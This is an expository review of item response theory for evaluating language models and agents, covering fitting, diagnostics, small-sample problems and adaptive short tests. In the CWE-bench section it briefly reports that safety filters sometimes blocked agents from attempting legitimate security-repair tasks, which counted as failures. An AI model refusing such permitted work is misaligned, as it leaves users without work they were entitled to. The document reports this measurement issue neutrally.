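Weak data often produce extreme estimates. In a second set of video games, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimated difficulties from −29.58 to 84.53, on a scale where most abilities typically lie between −3 and 3. An almost flat item curve can cross 50% far beyond the ability of any agent, so a difficulty of 84.53 doesn't necessarily mean that the game is extremely hard. When the curve is that flat, b carries little information about the item.

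The choice of formula depends partly on the number of agents, because all of an item's parameters have to be estimated from one column of results. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, started with the 3PL and removed the guessing parameter c from each item where it wasn't significantly different from zero.

Separate fits also produce separate scales, because each benchmark's item difficulties are relative to the group of models tested on it. Batzner and colleagues fitted the Rasch model separately to three benchmarks and concluded that the items of Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game, were generally harder than those of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Wordle Arena fit used 46 models and the GPQA Diamond fit used 69, so the comparison holds only if the two groups are about equally able.

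### The first studies

Lalor and colleagues built their scale from people's answers. They took 180 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset in which the test taker decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All five of the dataset's original annotators had agreed on the label for half of the pairs, and four of the five had agreed for the other half. About 1,000 people recruited online then labelled each half.

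After each fit, the team removed items that matched their curves poorly, depended on other items, or had curves too flat to separate people. They refitted the rest and repeated the process until no more items needed removing, which took between two and six rounds. A program with an ability of 1.2 on the finished scale is 1.2 standard deviations above the average of these people. Lalor and colleagues found that programs with high accuracy didn't always have high ability scores.

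Their filtering also changed the test by removing, from the half with less agreement, every pair whose correct answer was that the second sentence follows from the first. Because the item parameters were estimated from people's responses, a program's score is valid only if the items work the same way for programs.

In papers from 2016 and 2019, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, as the test takers and single data points as the items. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo then applied the approach to games, with about 40 techniques playing Atari games and 23 competition programs playing a second collection. Ranking the techniques by 2PL ability gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by average score.

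Two studies in 2021 applied IRT to established language benchmarks. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) modelled the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They wanted to improve leaderboards rather than replace them. They studied how reliable the rankings were and used the fitted model to find annotation errors, detect overfitting and decide which new examples were worth annotating.

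Vania and colleagues compared whole datasets. They trained 18 language models and tested each at five stages of training, which gave 90 rows. They included the partly trained versions because a fit to strong models alone can be poor. But five versions of one model are probably more alike than five separate models, so the 90 rows contain less information than rows from 90 separate models would.

To find out which datasets could still measure progress, they calculated the slope of each item's curve at the ability of the best model. If we ignore guessing, the slope is a·P·(1 − P). If the best model has θ = 2 and an item has a = 1, the slope is 0.25 when b = 2, but only about 0.02 when b = −2, because the model succeeds 98% of the time. An item far too hard for the model also has a low slope, so a low slope alone doesn't show that an item is too easy.

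SNLI and two similar datasets had low slopes and seemed largely saturated, meaning that strong models had little left to gain. Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO left the most room for improvement. Across 22 datasets, the slopes correlated only weakly (0.21) with how far a strong model trailed people. A dataset with a large gap to human performance may therefore still be poor at separating the next few models.

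### What a negative discrimination reveals

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found negative values of a, which mean that the item curve falls as ability rises, for four of the 41 Atari games they could fit and six of 154 game variants in the other collection.

One of the four was *Tennis*. A player needs fairly elaborate behaviour to win any points, but can avoid losing many by never serving. The paper suggests that weak techniques may have done relatively well this way. If so, the problem was a scoring rule that rewarded something other than skill, rather than a wrong answer key.

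*Tennis* also shows why b is unreliable as a measure of difficulty when a is negative. Its b of 8.22 was the highest of all the Atari games, but its a was −0.13, so the 2PL formula gives an agent with θ = 0 a 74% chance of success. An evaluator who sorted the games by b would wrongly rank it as the hardest.

Evaluators can look for such items without fitting an IRT model. Jiang and colleagues correlated the score on each item with the total score on all the others, using 66 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 72 newer models on its successor, MMLU-Pro. Far fewer items had low or negative correlations in MMLU-Pro, whose developers had tried to remove noisy questions. Some remained even after expert review, so the check can catch problems that reviewers miss. But someone still has to read the flagged questions, because the correlation doesn't show what is wrong and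 can be negative by chance when there are few agents.

### PSN-IRT

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimate the parameters with neural networks, in a system called PSN-IRT. One network receives a code that identifies a language model and outputs its ability. Another receives a code that identifies an item and outputs a, b, c and a fourth parameter, d. The system puts these values into the four-parameter formula, or 4PL:

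P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The chance of success now levels off at d instead of 1, which allows for items that even the most capable agents sometimes fail. Zhou and colleagues call d the item's feasibility. Training adjusts both networks until P matches the observed results as closely as possible. The codes contain no information about an item's text, so adding new items requires retraining the networks.

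PSN-IRT was fitted to the results of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, with a fifth of the results held back for testing. It predicted 80.0% of the held-back results correctly, compared with 72.1% for the 4PL fitted by maximum likelihood, a standard method. With the Rasch formula, PSN-IRT reached 79.5% and maximum likelihood 72.2%. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from how the parameters are estimated, and the three extra parameters per item add only half a percentage point to PSN-IRT's accuracy.

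They also report more stable rankings. They estimated abilities separately from two halves of the held-back results and got the same order of models both times. With several of the other methods, only one pair of models out of 66 changed places.

Their main finding is that the benchmarks were too easy for the best models. Few items had a difficulty above 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. Slopes at the best model's ability were low on most benchmarks, and lowest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. HellaSwag was among the datasets with the most room for improvement in 2021, but was now the second easiest of the 11 benchmarks.

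The claim about difficulty depends heavily on d. When strong models fail an item, the 4PL can fit this with either a high b or a low d, and results from 12 models often aren't enough to tell which is right. If d is low, a benchmark can have low difficulties and still be hard to do well on. For example, on an item with the average parameters of GPQA Diamond (a = 0.86, b = 0.19, c = 0.15 and d = 0.64), an agent with θ = 3 has only a 60% chance of success, even though its ability is far above the item's difficulty.

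Zhou and colleagues take low feasibility, which they find mostly in science benchmarks, as a sign of vague or flawed questions. They may be right about some items, but others may have been too hard for the 12 models tested. Results from stronger models would help separate the two, because models eventually solve hard questions that are well posed.

They also warn of contamination, meaning that benchmark questions appeared in the models' training data. Their evidence is that many items have unusually high values of c. For one four-option psychology question that was available online, c was 0.75, although blind guessing would succeed only 25% of the time. A high c is a good reason to check an item, but it is weak evidence of contamination. Only four of the 12 models were weak, so the estimate of c depends on very few results, and several weak models may get a question right because the fact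 is widely known.

### A fit to agents with repeated attempts

All of these studies scored one result per agent and item. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to results from agents that attempted each task four times. In its 250 tasks, an agent has to find and repair security flaws in real software without knowing what kind of flaw to look for or how many places it affects. A repair passes if it blocks the attack and leaves the software working.

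Each cell of the matrix contains the number of successes, from 0 to 4, for one agent on one task. The model treats the attempts in a cell as independent, with the same chance of success, which depends on θ − b, the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. All 11 agents made four attempts at all 250 tasks, so ranking them by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by average score. The fit also places every task on the same scale as the agents.

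The agents fell into three tiers. Each of them is a language model in a particular scaffold.

| Tier | Language models | Chance of success on the task of median difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra | 77% |
| Middle | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 61% |
| Lower | GLM 5.3, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Qwen 3.8 Max | 42% |

The steps between the tiers are almost equal on the ability scale, at about 0.77 each. The uncertainty intervals within the top tier overlap, so the fit doesn't support a firm ranking of its four members.

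Sixty-six tasks had an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so the model puts that agent's chance of solving each one below 50%. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues refitted the model to resampled data, the number of such tasks ranged from 48 to 78. No agent ever solved 20 of the 250 tasks, and these must be among the 66, because a Rasch fit to a complete matrix assigns the highest difficulties to the tasks with the fewest successes. Agents solved each of the other 46 at least once.

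A single ability score doesn't capture some differences between agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar average scores, 67.1% and 64.2%, so the Rasch model predicts a similar pattern of successes. But Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results across attempts on 66 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on only 44, so retrying helps Claude Opus 5.5 more. GPT-6 Astra also solved 17 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

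The scoring also affects what ability means here, because an attempt counted as a failure if a safety filter blocked the request. That is reasonable for someone choosing an agent to use, but it means θ reflects both how well an agent repairs software and how often its safety filter lets it try.

### Average accuracy or latent ability

Under the 2PL, agents with the same average on the same tasks can receive different ability estimates. For example, if two tasks have the same difficulty (b = 0) but different discriminations (a = 2 and a = 0.5), an agent that solves only the first task receives a higher estimate than an agent that solves only the second.

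The best-fitting θ is the value at which the expected number of successes, weighted by discrimination, equals the observed one:

Σ a·P = Σ a·y

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The observed total is 2 for A and 0.5 for B. At θ = 0.86, the chances of success are 85% on the sharp task and 61% on the blunt one, and 2 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.61 is about 2. For B, the same calculation gives θ = −0.86.

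| Agent | Task with a = 2 | Task with a = 0.5 | Accuracy | Rasch ability | 2PL ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solved | Failed | 50% | 0 | 0.86 |
| B | Failed | Solved | 50% | 0 | −0.86 |

On a new task with a = 1 and b = 0, the 2PL would give A a 70% chance of success and B a 30% chance. Two results are far too few to justify that prediction, since each ability estimate has a standard error of about 1.3. But the same weighting applies in a battery of a thousand items, where the estimates look much more precise.

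The case for weighting is that success on a task with low discrimination is weak evidence of ability, because agents of low ability often solve it too. Lalor and colleagues criticise ordinary accuracy for giving all items equal weight.

One objection to weighting tasks by their discrimination, a, is that the weights come from the other agents' results rather than the value of the task. A task usually gets a high a when agents that solve it also tend to solve most of the others. In a battery with 90 programming tasks and 10 translation tasks, the translation tasks will tend to get low discriminations if skill in translation is only loosely related to skill in programming, and a good translator will get little credit for them. If a is negative, solving the task lowers an agent's estimated ability, which is hard to defend if the task is valid.

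Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that the two methods assume different theories of capability. Averaging treats capability as expected performance on a particular set of questions, while IRT treats it as an unobserved quantity that produces the answers. They consider neither theory strictly better, but want evaluators to state which one they use. In their experiment with seven open language models on eight sets of tasks, the two methods mostly ranked the models alike. One model had the same accuracy on two of the sets but a higher estimated ability on the set with harder questions.

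The Rasch model corrects for difficulty in this way without giving any item extra weight. This is much less controversial than weighting items by discrimination, as the 2PL and its extensions do. The dispute over weighting is about what the score is for. If the items are a fair sample of the work an agent will do, the average score directly estimates the agent's success at that work, and reweighting the items makes the estimate worse. If the items are only indirect evidence of a broader ability, weighting can help, as long as the discriminations are accurate and one ability explains most of the results.

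Jo and Wilson raise another problem that neither method addresses. Both methods treat an agent's unexpected errors as random noise, but language models can be consistently sensitive to how a question is worded. Most benchmarks word each question in only one way, so evaluators can't tell from the results whether a model struggles with the subject matter or the wording. Jo and Wilson therefore used several wordings of each question. They also advise evaluators to analyse the same results under more than one theory and to explain any disagreement.

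## Checking estimates made from few models

Weighting items by discrimination helps only when the discrimination estimates are accurate. Accurate estimates are hard to get in AI evaluation, where a column of the response matrix may hold only 12 results.

### How AI data differ from human test data

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues point out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) that data sets from human testing tend to have thousands of test takers. Their matrix has up to 192 language models and 5,067 usable items. Zhou and colleagues fitted PSN-IRT to 12 models and 41,871 items. By contrast, *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) simulates human tests of 20 and 30 items, which are typical lengths for tests that also record response times.

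This imbalance makes agents easy to measure and items hard to measure. Under the Rasch model, each result adds P(1 − P) to the information about the agent's ability, and the same amount to the information about the item's difficulty. That amount is at most 0.25, when P is 50%. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information, so N results give a standard error of at least 2/√N. For an agent that takes 1,000 items, the minimum is 0.06. An item's difficulty depends on the number of agents instead:

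| Agents that attempt the item once | Smallest possible standard error of b |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

These are best cases, in which the evaluator already knows every agent's ability and each agent has an even chance of success. The 2PL must also estimate each item's discrimination, *a*, from the same results. In simulations with the 2PL, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found that errors in the item estimates shrink with the square root of the number of models, so halving the errors takes four times as many models.

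A second difference is the shape of the ability distribution. Many estimation methods assume a normal distribution, but a set of language models may have many weak members and a few strong ones, or several clusters. Human data can break the assumption too. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (Lee, 2026) fitted both a normal and a flexible distribution to each of 504 data sets. The flexible fits included skewed distributions, heavy tails and occasionally several peaks. An evaluator can detect such a shape with a thousand test takers but not with a dozen.

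Clusters often form because models share an origin, and related models aren't independent test takers. Takayama and Shimizu analysed results from 6,544 model entries on the knowledge test MMLU. In one subject, models with similar average scores fell into separate bands when plotted against estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from those of the company Mistral. Takayama and Shimizu calculated standard errors for item parameters by assuming that models are independent, an assumption that related models can violate.

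A formula from survey statistics estimates how many unrelated models would provide as much information as a set of related ones. If N models come in families of m, and the parts of their results that ability doesn't explain have a correlation of r within each family, the equivalent number is about N / (1 + (m − 1)r). For 100 models in ten families of ten, with r = 0.5, it is about 18.

### Four estimators in 18,000 simulated conditions

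With real results, nobody knows the true parameters, so a wrong estimate can go unnoticed. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues therefore used simulations in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026). They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and generated response matrices under three common IRT models. They then compared four estimators used in recent benchmark studies.

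| Estimator | How it works | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Averages over an assumed distribution of abilities to find the item parameters that make the results most probable | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) | Draws many sets of parameter values, with plausible values appearing more often | Sun and colleagues |
| Variational inference | Approximates the range of plausible values with simpler distributions | Vania and colleagues |
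| Neural pseudo-Siamese estimator | Trains one network for the models and another for the items | Zhou and colleagues |

Jiang and colleagues examined whether each estimator could finish the computation and give reliable model rankings, performance predictions and item parameters across 18,000 conditions. Classical estimators, such as marginal maximum likelihood, could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable ones, such as the neural estimator, could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. An evaluator with a large benchmark and few models therefore can't solve the problem just by switching software.

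Thirty test takers were too few to recover item parameters well, according to the summary of the study in Bulut (2026), *Model or Scaffold?*. Zhou and colleagues had only 12 models. PSN-IRT's accurate predictions don't establish that its item parameters are right, because quite different parameters can give similar predictions for the same models.

Rankings are more reliable than item parameters when every agent has attempted every item. Under the Rasch model, the ranking then depends only on the number of correct answers, so errors in the difficulties can't change it. The 2PL's discriminations could change it, but they may not matter much in practice. Bulut found a correlation of 0.995 between Rasch and 2PL abilities on 166 runs of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Errors in the item parameters matter more when agents have attempted different items, or when an evaluator uses the parameters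 to choose which items to keep.

### How a fit breaks down

An item that splits the agents perfectly, with every agent above some ability succeeding and every agent below it failing, has no finite best estimate of a. Suppose six agents have abilities of −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and only the three more able ones solve an item. If b is 0, the 2PL gives this exact pattern the following probabilities:

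| Discrimination a | Probability of the pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 99% |

A larger *a* always fits better, because it brings the item curve closer to a vertical step. An estimator that only maximizes fit will keep raising *a* until it reaches a limit in the software.

The first row also gives the chance that an ordinary item, with a = 1 and b = 0, splits these agents this way by luck. A perfect split at any other point, such as only the two most able agents succeeding, also leaves a with no finite best estimate. The chance of getting any one of these splits is about 43%, so about 430 of 1,000 ordinary items would appear infinitely sharp. An evaluator who has few agents and keeps the items that look most discriminating may mostly be keeping items that split the agents by luck. Such splits become rarer as more agents attempt each item.

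The usual remedy is a prior on a that makes extreme values implausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a log-normal prior, under which the logarithm of a is normally distributed. They also put a normal prior on the item's intercept, −a·b, because very easy and very hard items can make the estimate of b diverge in a similar way. The priors left most item parameters unchanged.

For the six agents above, a log-normal prior centred on a = 1 gives a most probable value of about 1.4 if the standard deviation of ln a is 1, and about 1.1 if it is 0.5. Both estimates are usable, but they depend largely on the choice of prior, because the data show little more than that a is probably not small. Evaluators should therefore report the prior and check whether their conclusions hold under a different one.

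Another drawback of a log-normal prior is that it allows only positive values of a, so it hides the negative discriminations that can reveal faulty items. An evaluator should look for those items before using the prior.

The Rasch model avoids the problem by fixing a at 1. Sun and colleagues compared it with the 2PL using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The Rasch model had the better BIC on 21 of 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the 2PL fits had problems. For the mathematics benchmark Gaokao2023en, the Rasch fit had no divergent transitions, which are steps where the MCMC calculation becomes inaccurate, but the 2PL fit had 983 in a run that kept 4,000 draws.

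Most of those fits used 12 models. With up to 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that all items discriminate equally well on each of their eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but having more models does make differences in discrimination easier to detect. A preference for the Rasch model in a small study may only mean that there are too few models to estimate anything more complex, so it isn't good evidence that the items discriminate equally well.

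### Checking a fit

Four checks cover different ways in which a fit can go wrong.

| Check | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|
| Count results that contradict the overall ranking | One scale may not describe the data |
| Simulate from the fitted model and refit | There are too few agents for this formula or estimator |
| Fit two halves of the agents separately | The item parameters depend on which agents took part |
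| Predict agents that the fit left out | The item parameters don't carry over to new agents |

Evaluators can count contradictions in the results before fitting anything. Sun and colleagues rank the models by overall success rate, then compare every pair of models on every item. The model inversion rate is the share of these comparisons in which the stronger model does worse. The item inversion rate is the share of comparisons in which a model does worse on the easier of two items. They accept rates up to 0.3, and all 25 benchmarks passed. The model inversion rate was 0.04 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 0.26 on MedQA, a set of medical questions.

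A fixed threshold can mislead when each agent has made only one attempt. Two agents that each have a 50% chance of solving every item produce an inversion 25% of the time by luck and tie half the time. If ties stay in the total, this 25% rate falls below a threshold of 0.3, so noise passes the check. Evaluators can leave out the ties, or compare the observed rate with the rate in matrices simulated from the fitted model.

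Sun and colleagues also check that the results aren't all successes or all failures. They calculate 4p(1 − p) for each model, where p is the model's success rate, and require the average across models to be at least 0.3. They then do the same for the items. A success rate of 50% gives a value of 1, while a rate of 95% gives 0.19.

Jiang and colleagues recommend the second check, simulating from one's own fitted model, according to Bulut. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), which applies IRT to language models that mark short answers, describes how to do it:

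1. Use the fitted values to calculate each agent's chance of success on each item.
2. Draw a new matrix of successes and failures with those chances.
3. Fit the new matrix with the same procedure as the original, then match the mean and standard deviation of the two scales.
4. Compare the new estimates with the values that generated the data.

A comparison of estimated and true values should include the typical error as well as the correlation. In Bulut's simulated leaderboards, the estimated task difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones, but the true difficulties were so spread out that typical errors could still be about 0.4. Accurate estimates in a simulation also don't show that the IRT model is right, because simulated agents follow its formula by construction and real ones may not.

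Splitting the agents into halves uses only real results and is a good test of discriminations, because a value that is high by luck in one half should shrink in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues raised this to 68% with their priors.

Leaving out one model at a time is a much weaker test. Sun and colleagues did this for the 21 benchmarks on which they had tested the same 12 models. On each benchmark, the difficulties estimated from 11 models had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with those estimated from all 12. This shows that no single model has a large effect on the estimates, but the two fits share most of their data, so another set of 12 models could still give different difficulties.

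To test predictions, the evaluator should hold out whole agents. Zhou and colleagues held out only individual results, so all 12 models contributed to the fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the items on 75% of their models and tested them on the other 25%, in each of 20 random splits. Random splits can put two versions of the same model on opposite sides, which makes the items look more reliable than they are. Keeping each model family on one side would make the test stricter, both here and when comparing halves.

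### Repeated attempts and probability-valued answers

Evaluators who can't find more models can get more information from the ones they have, most simply by repeating each item, as Sun and colleagues did up to 32 times. If 12 agents attempt an item 32 times each, and the fit treats all 384 results as independent, the smallest possible standard error of b falls from 0.58 to 0.10.

That figure is too optimistic if an agent is unusually weak or strong on the item, because the quirk recurs on every attempt. Suppose such quirks typically shift an agent's effective ability on the item by one unit. With 12 agents, they leave an error of about 0.29 in b, however many attempts each agent makes. Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated queries may reduce noise but don't create additional independent respondents. Adding an unrelated model usually improves item estimates more than another round of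 attempts does.

Another source of information is the probability that a language model gives to each answer option. If a model gives 60% to the correct option, an ordinary evaluation records a 1 or a 0, while a probability-valued one records 0.6. Takayama and Shimizu's method, fractional-response IRT, fits both kinds of result with one 2PL. A cell with the value q contributes

q·ln(P) + (1 − q)·ln(1 − P)

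to the quantity that the fit maximises. For q = 1 or q = 0 this is the usual term for a success or a failure, so models with only right-or-wrong results can share a scale with the others.

In the simulations, adding 50 models with probability-valued results to 100 models with binary results reduced the errors in the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 more with binary results. A value between 0 and 1 can't vary more than a binary result with the same average, so probabilities should have some advantage. But the size of that advantage depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and Takayama and Shimizu chose that noise level instead of estimating it from real models.

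More data can also make the estimates worse. Adding models with binary results to 100 models with probability-valued results raised the errors in the item estimates at first, and the errors fell only after many more models were added. The method weights every observation equally, so the noisier binary results dilute the more precise ones.

Combining the two kinds of result also requires them to have the same expected value, which may not hold for the MMLU data. Takayama and Shimizu had probabilities for 22 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and binary results for the same models from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. The binary results tended to give higher ability estimates. A model that gives 40% to the correct option and 20% to each of three others scores 0.4 by probability, but it scores 1 if it always picks the most probable option. When they converted the probabilities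 into picks this way, the average scores moved much closer to HELM's.

Testing thousands of models doesn't make an uninformative item useful. In the high-school mathematics part of MMLU, 121 of the 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero. Probabilities are also unavailable for many of the models evaluators most want to compare, because some companies don't release them and a model that reasons before it answers has no direct probability for each option at the start.

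## Shortening a battery and choosing tasks adaptively

Many items in a large benchmark add almost nothing to the estimate of an agent's ability, so an evaluator can often leave most of them out. This can save a lot of computing time, since running a single language model on HELM took over 4,000 GPU hours, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). Evaluators either give the same short set of items to every agent or use adaptive testing, which chooses each item based on the agent's earlier answers.

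### Why a few items can be enough

Under the 2PL, one result adds this much information about an agent's ability:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The formula comes from the logarithm of the probability of the result. Its rate of change with θ is a(y − P), where y is again the result (1 or 0). Information is the variance of that rate. Only y varies, and its variance is P(1 − P), so the information is a²P(1 − P). With a = 1, this is the Rasch version used earlier.

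The standard error is about one divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows how many items with a = 1 an evaluator needs for two levels of precision.

| Agent's chance of success on each item | Information per item | Items for a standard error of 0.4 | Items for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 40 | 157 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 132 | 527 |

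An item that an agent has an even chance of passing gives about as much information as five items that it passes 95% of the time. At even odds, an item with discrimination a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1. But this advantage disappears when the agent's ability is far from the item's difficulty. For an agent two units above the difficulty of both items, the item with a = 2 gives 0.07 units of information and the one with a = 1 gives 0.10. An evaluator therefore needs a rough estimate of an agent's ability before choosing the best items for it. The calculation also assumes that the item parameters are correct.

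### Fixed short tests

Two projects from 2024 built short tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which then covered six benchmarks with about 29,000 items in total. Polo and colleagues had results from 395 language models. They used three quarters of the models to build their test and the rest to check it. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a version of the 2PL in which each model has several abilities.
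2. Sort each benchmark's items into 100 clusters with similar parameters.
3. Keep the item nearest the centre of each cluster, and weight it by the cluster's size.
4. Combine the weighted score on these items with the fitted model's predictions for all the others.

With 100 items per benchmark, the estimated scores were wrong by about 2 percentage points on average, even for models newer than the ones used to build the test. For MMLU, this meant running 100 items instead of about 14,000. By comparison, if a model gets half of a benchmark right, its score on 100 random items is typically wrong by about 4 points.

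In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) doubted that 395 models were enough to estimate up to 15 abilities per model. They collected results from more than 5,000 models and fitted one ability per benchmark. They removed items that were very easy or unrelated to the total score, then tried random subsets to reduce each benchmark to 350 items. Finally, they divided the ability range into bands and picked the most informative item in each, so that the test would suit both weak and strong models. This left 858 of the original 28,632 items.

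A regression then predicted each full score from the results on all six short tests. Its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, averaged 1.24 points across the individual benchmarks and was 0.58 points for the overall average score. The best of 10,000 random selections of the same size had an error of 0.80 points for the overall average score. The selection method helped, but the benchmarks were so repetitive that the best random selection came close.

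### Adaptive testing step by step

A fixed short test has to include items for every level of ability, so each agent takes some that are far too easy or too hard for it. An adaptive test avoids most of them. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use this procedure:

1. Fit the 2PL to results from earlier models that took the whole benchmark, and hold the item parameters fixed from then on.
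2. Give the new model a first item.
3. Estimate its ability from all its answers so far.
4. Give it the unused item with the most information at that ability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the test reaches a set length or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose every item has a = 1 and the first has b = 0. One success would make the best-fitting ability infinite, so the evaluator starts with a prior, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A success then raises the most probable ability from 0 to 0.40, and the next item should have a difficulty near 0.4. Success on that item raises the estimate to 0.74, and failure lowers it to 0.07.

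Adaptive tests differ in how they choose the first item. Hofmann and colleagues always start with the same item, whereas *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, starts with a random one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety benchmarks, and some short safety tests have only ten items.

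Hofmann and colleagues calibrated the items of the six leaderboard benchmarks on 102 models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during each model's training. The table compares their adaptive test with two simpler methods. Rank error is the gap between a model's predicted and actual rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the scores jump between successive points in training, relative to the overall change.

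| Method | Rank error, 50 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 50 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, average score | 15.2 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 11.1 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 8.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

Scoring with IRT accounts for most of the improvement in rank error, while choosing items adaptively accounts for most of the reduction in fluctuation. With 500 items, adaptive selection hardly improves rank error, because a large random sample already includes enough suitable items.

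The adaptive test also beat both fixed short tests, mainly by fluctuating less. At 100 items, its rank error was 8.7 and its fluctuation 6.1, compared with 9.8 and 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks. At about 143 items, its rank error was 8.6 and its fluctuation 5.5, compared with 8.7 and 17.9 for metabench. Earlier critics wrote of the "false promise" of IRT because short tests based on it gave noisy results. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that the fixed tests are noisy and attribute this to their not being adaptive.

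Adaptive selection also avoids many faulty items, because a wrong answer key tends to lower an item's discrimination. On MMLU, a random test of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and an adaptive one contained 0.01. In a trial that stopped each test once it reached a chosen precision, the number of items needed ranged from about 20 early in one model's training to over 80 midway through.

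Adaptive testing is well suited to these experiments because a model's ability changes so much during training that no single short test fits it throughout. Evaluators comparing finished models of similar ability would probably gain less from it.

*AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that adaptive tests should replace fixed benchmarks. It cites Rodriguez and colleagues, who used the information formula to choose 50 items from a benchmark of nearly 1,000. The short test's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark's, so about 95% of pairs of models were in the same order.

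Zhuang and colleagues reason that an AI system that keeps failing hard items doesn't need to attempt harder ones, because its estimated ability already predicts that it will fail them. This works if the system is more likely to fail harder items. But the calculator described earlier, which multiplies only even numbers, could fail a few easy items and never be given the hard ones it could solve.

### Tests for agents with scaffolds

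Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten, since many have only dozens or hundreds of tasks and each task can take many steps. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) studied eight agent benchmarks, with 45 to 307 tasks each. A single run on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163 and as much as $1,600.

Ndzomga's rule keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. This follows the information formula, with the pass rate in place of P. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the rule removed 44–70% of the tasks. For the six with cost data, it would save about $447 of a median $723 per agent if all tasks cost the same. The eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks in the range, too few for a reliable test.

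He then examined how well short tests predict results for agents unlike those used to choose the tasks. The table shows averages across several selection methods. R² is 1 for perfect score predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average score for every agent.

| Agents left out when choosing the tasks | Rank correlation with the full benchmark | R² for full scores |
|---|---|---|
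| One agent at a time | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.85 | 0.52 |

When the scaffold changes, predicted rankings hold up better than predicted scores. For example, if a formula fitted to old scaffolds predicts 40%, 50% and 60% for three agents with a new one, and they score 50%, 60% and 70%, every prediction is 10 points too low but the order is right. With Ndzomga's own rule, the average rank correlation was 0.93 for left-out scaffolds, and he advises evaluators to report only rankings from a shortened test.

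Part of that correlation is automatic, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. If all agents were equally able and differed only by luck, scores on a random 37% of the tasks would still correlate at about 0.6 with the full score. The evidence on new scaffolds is also limited for most of the benchmarks. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, had agents with 23 scaffolds, but the other seven benchmarks had two each.

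A short test can reproduce the full benchmark's ranking even when that ranking depends on the scaffold. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, Ndzomga's rule reached a rank correlation of 0.91 for left-out scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared how different scaffolds rank the same language models on that benchmark and found an agreement of only 0.15, with an uncertainty interval from almost 0 to 0.58. On CORE-Bench Hard, the agreement was 0.85. Ranking the language models themselves would require results from several scaffolds, even with a perfect short test.

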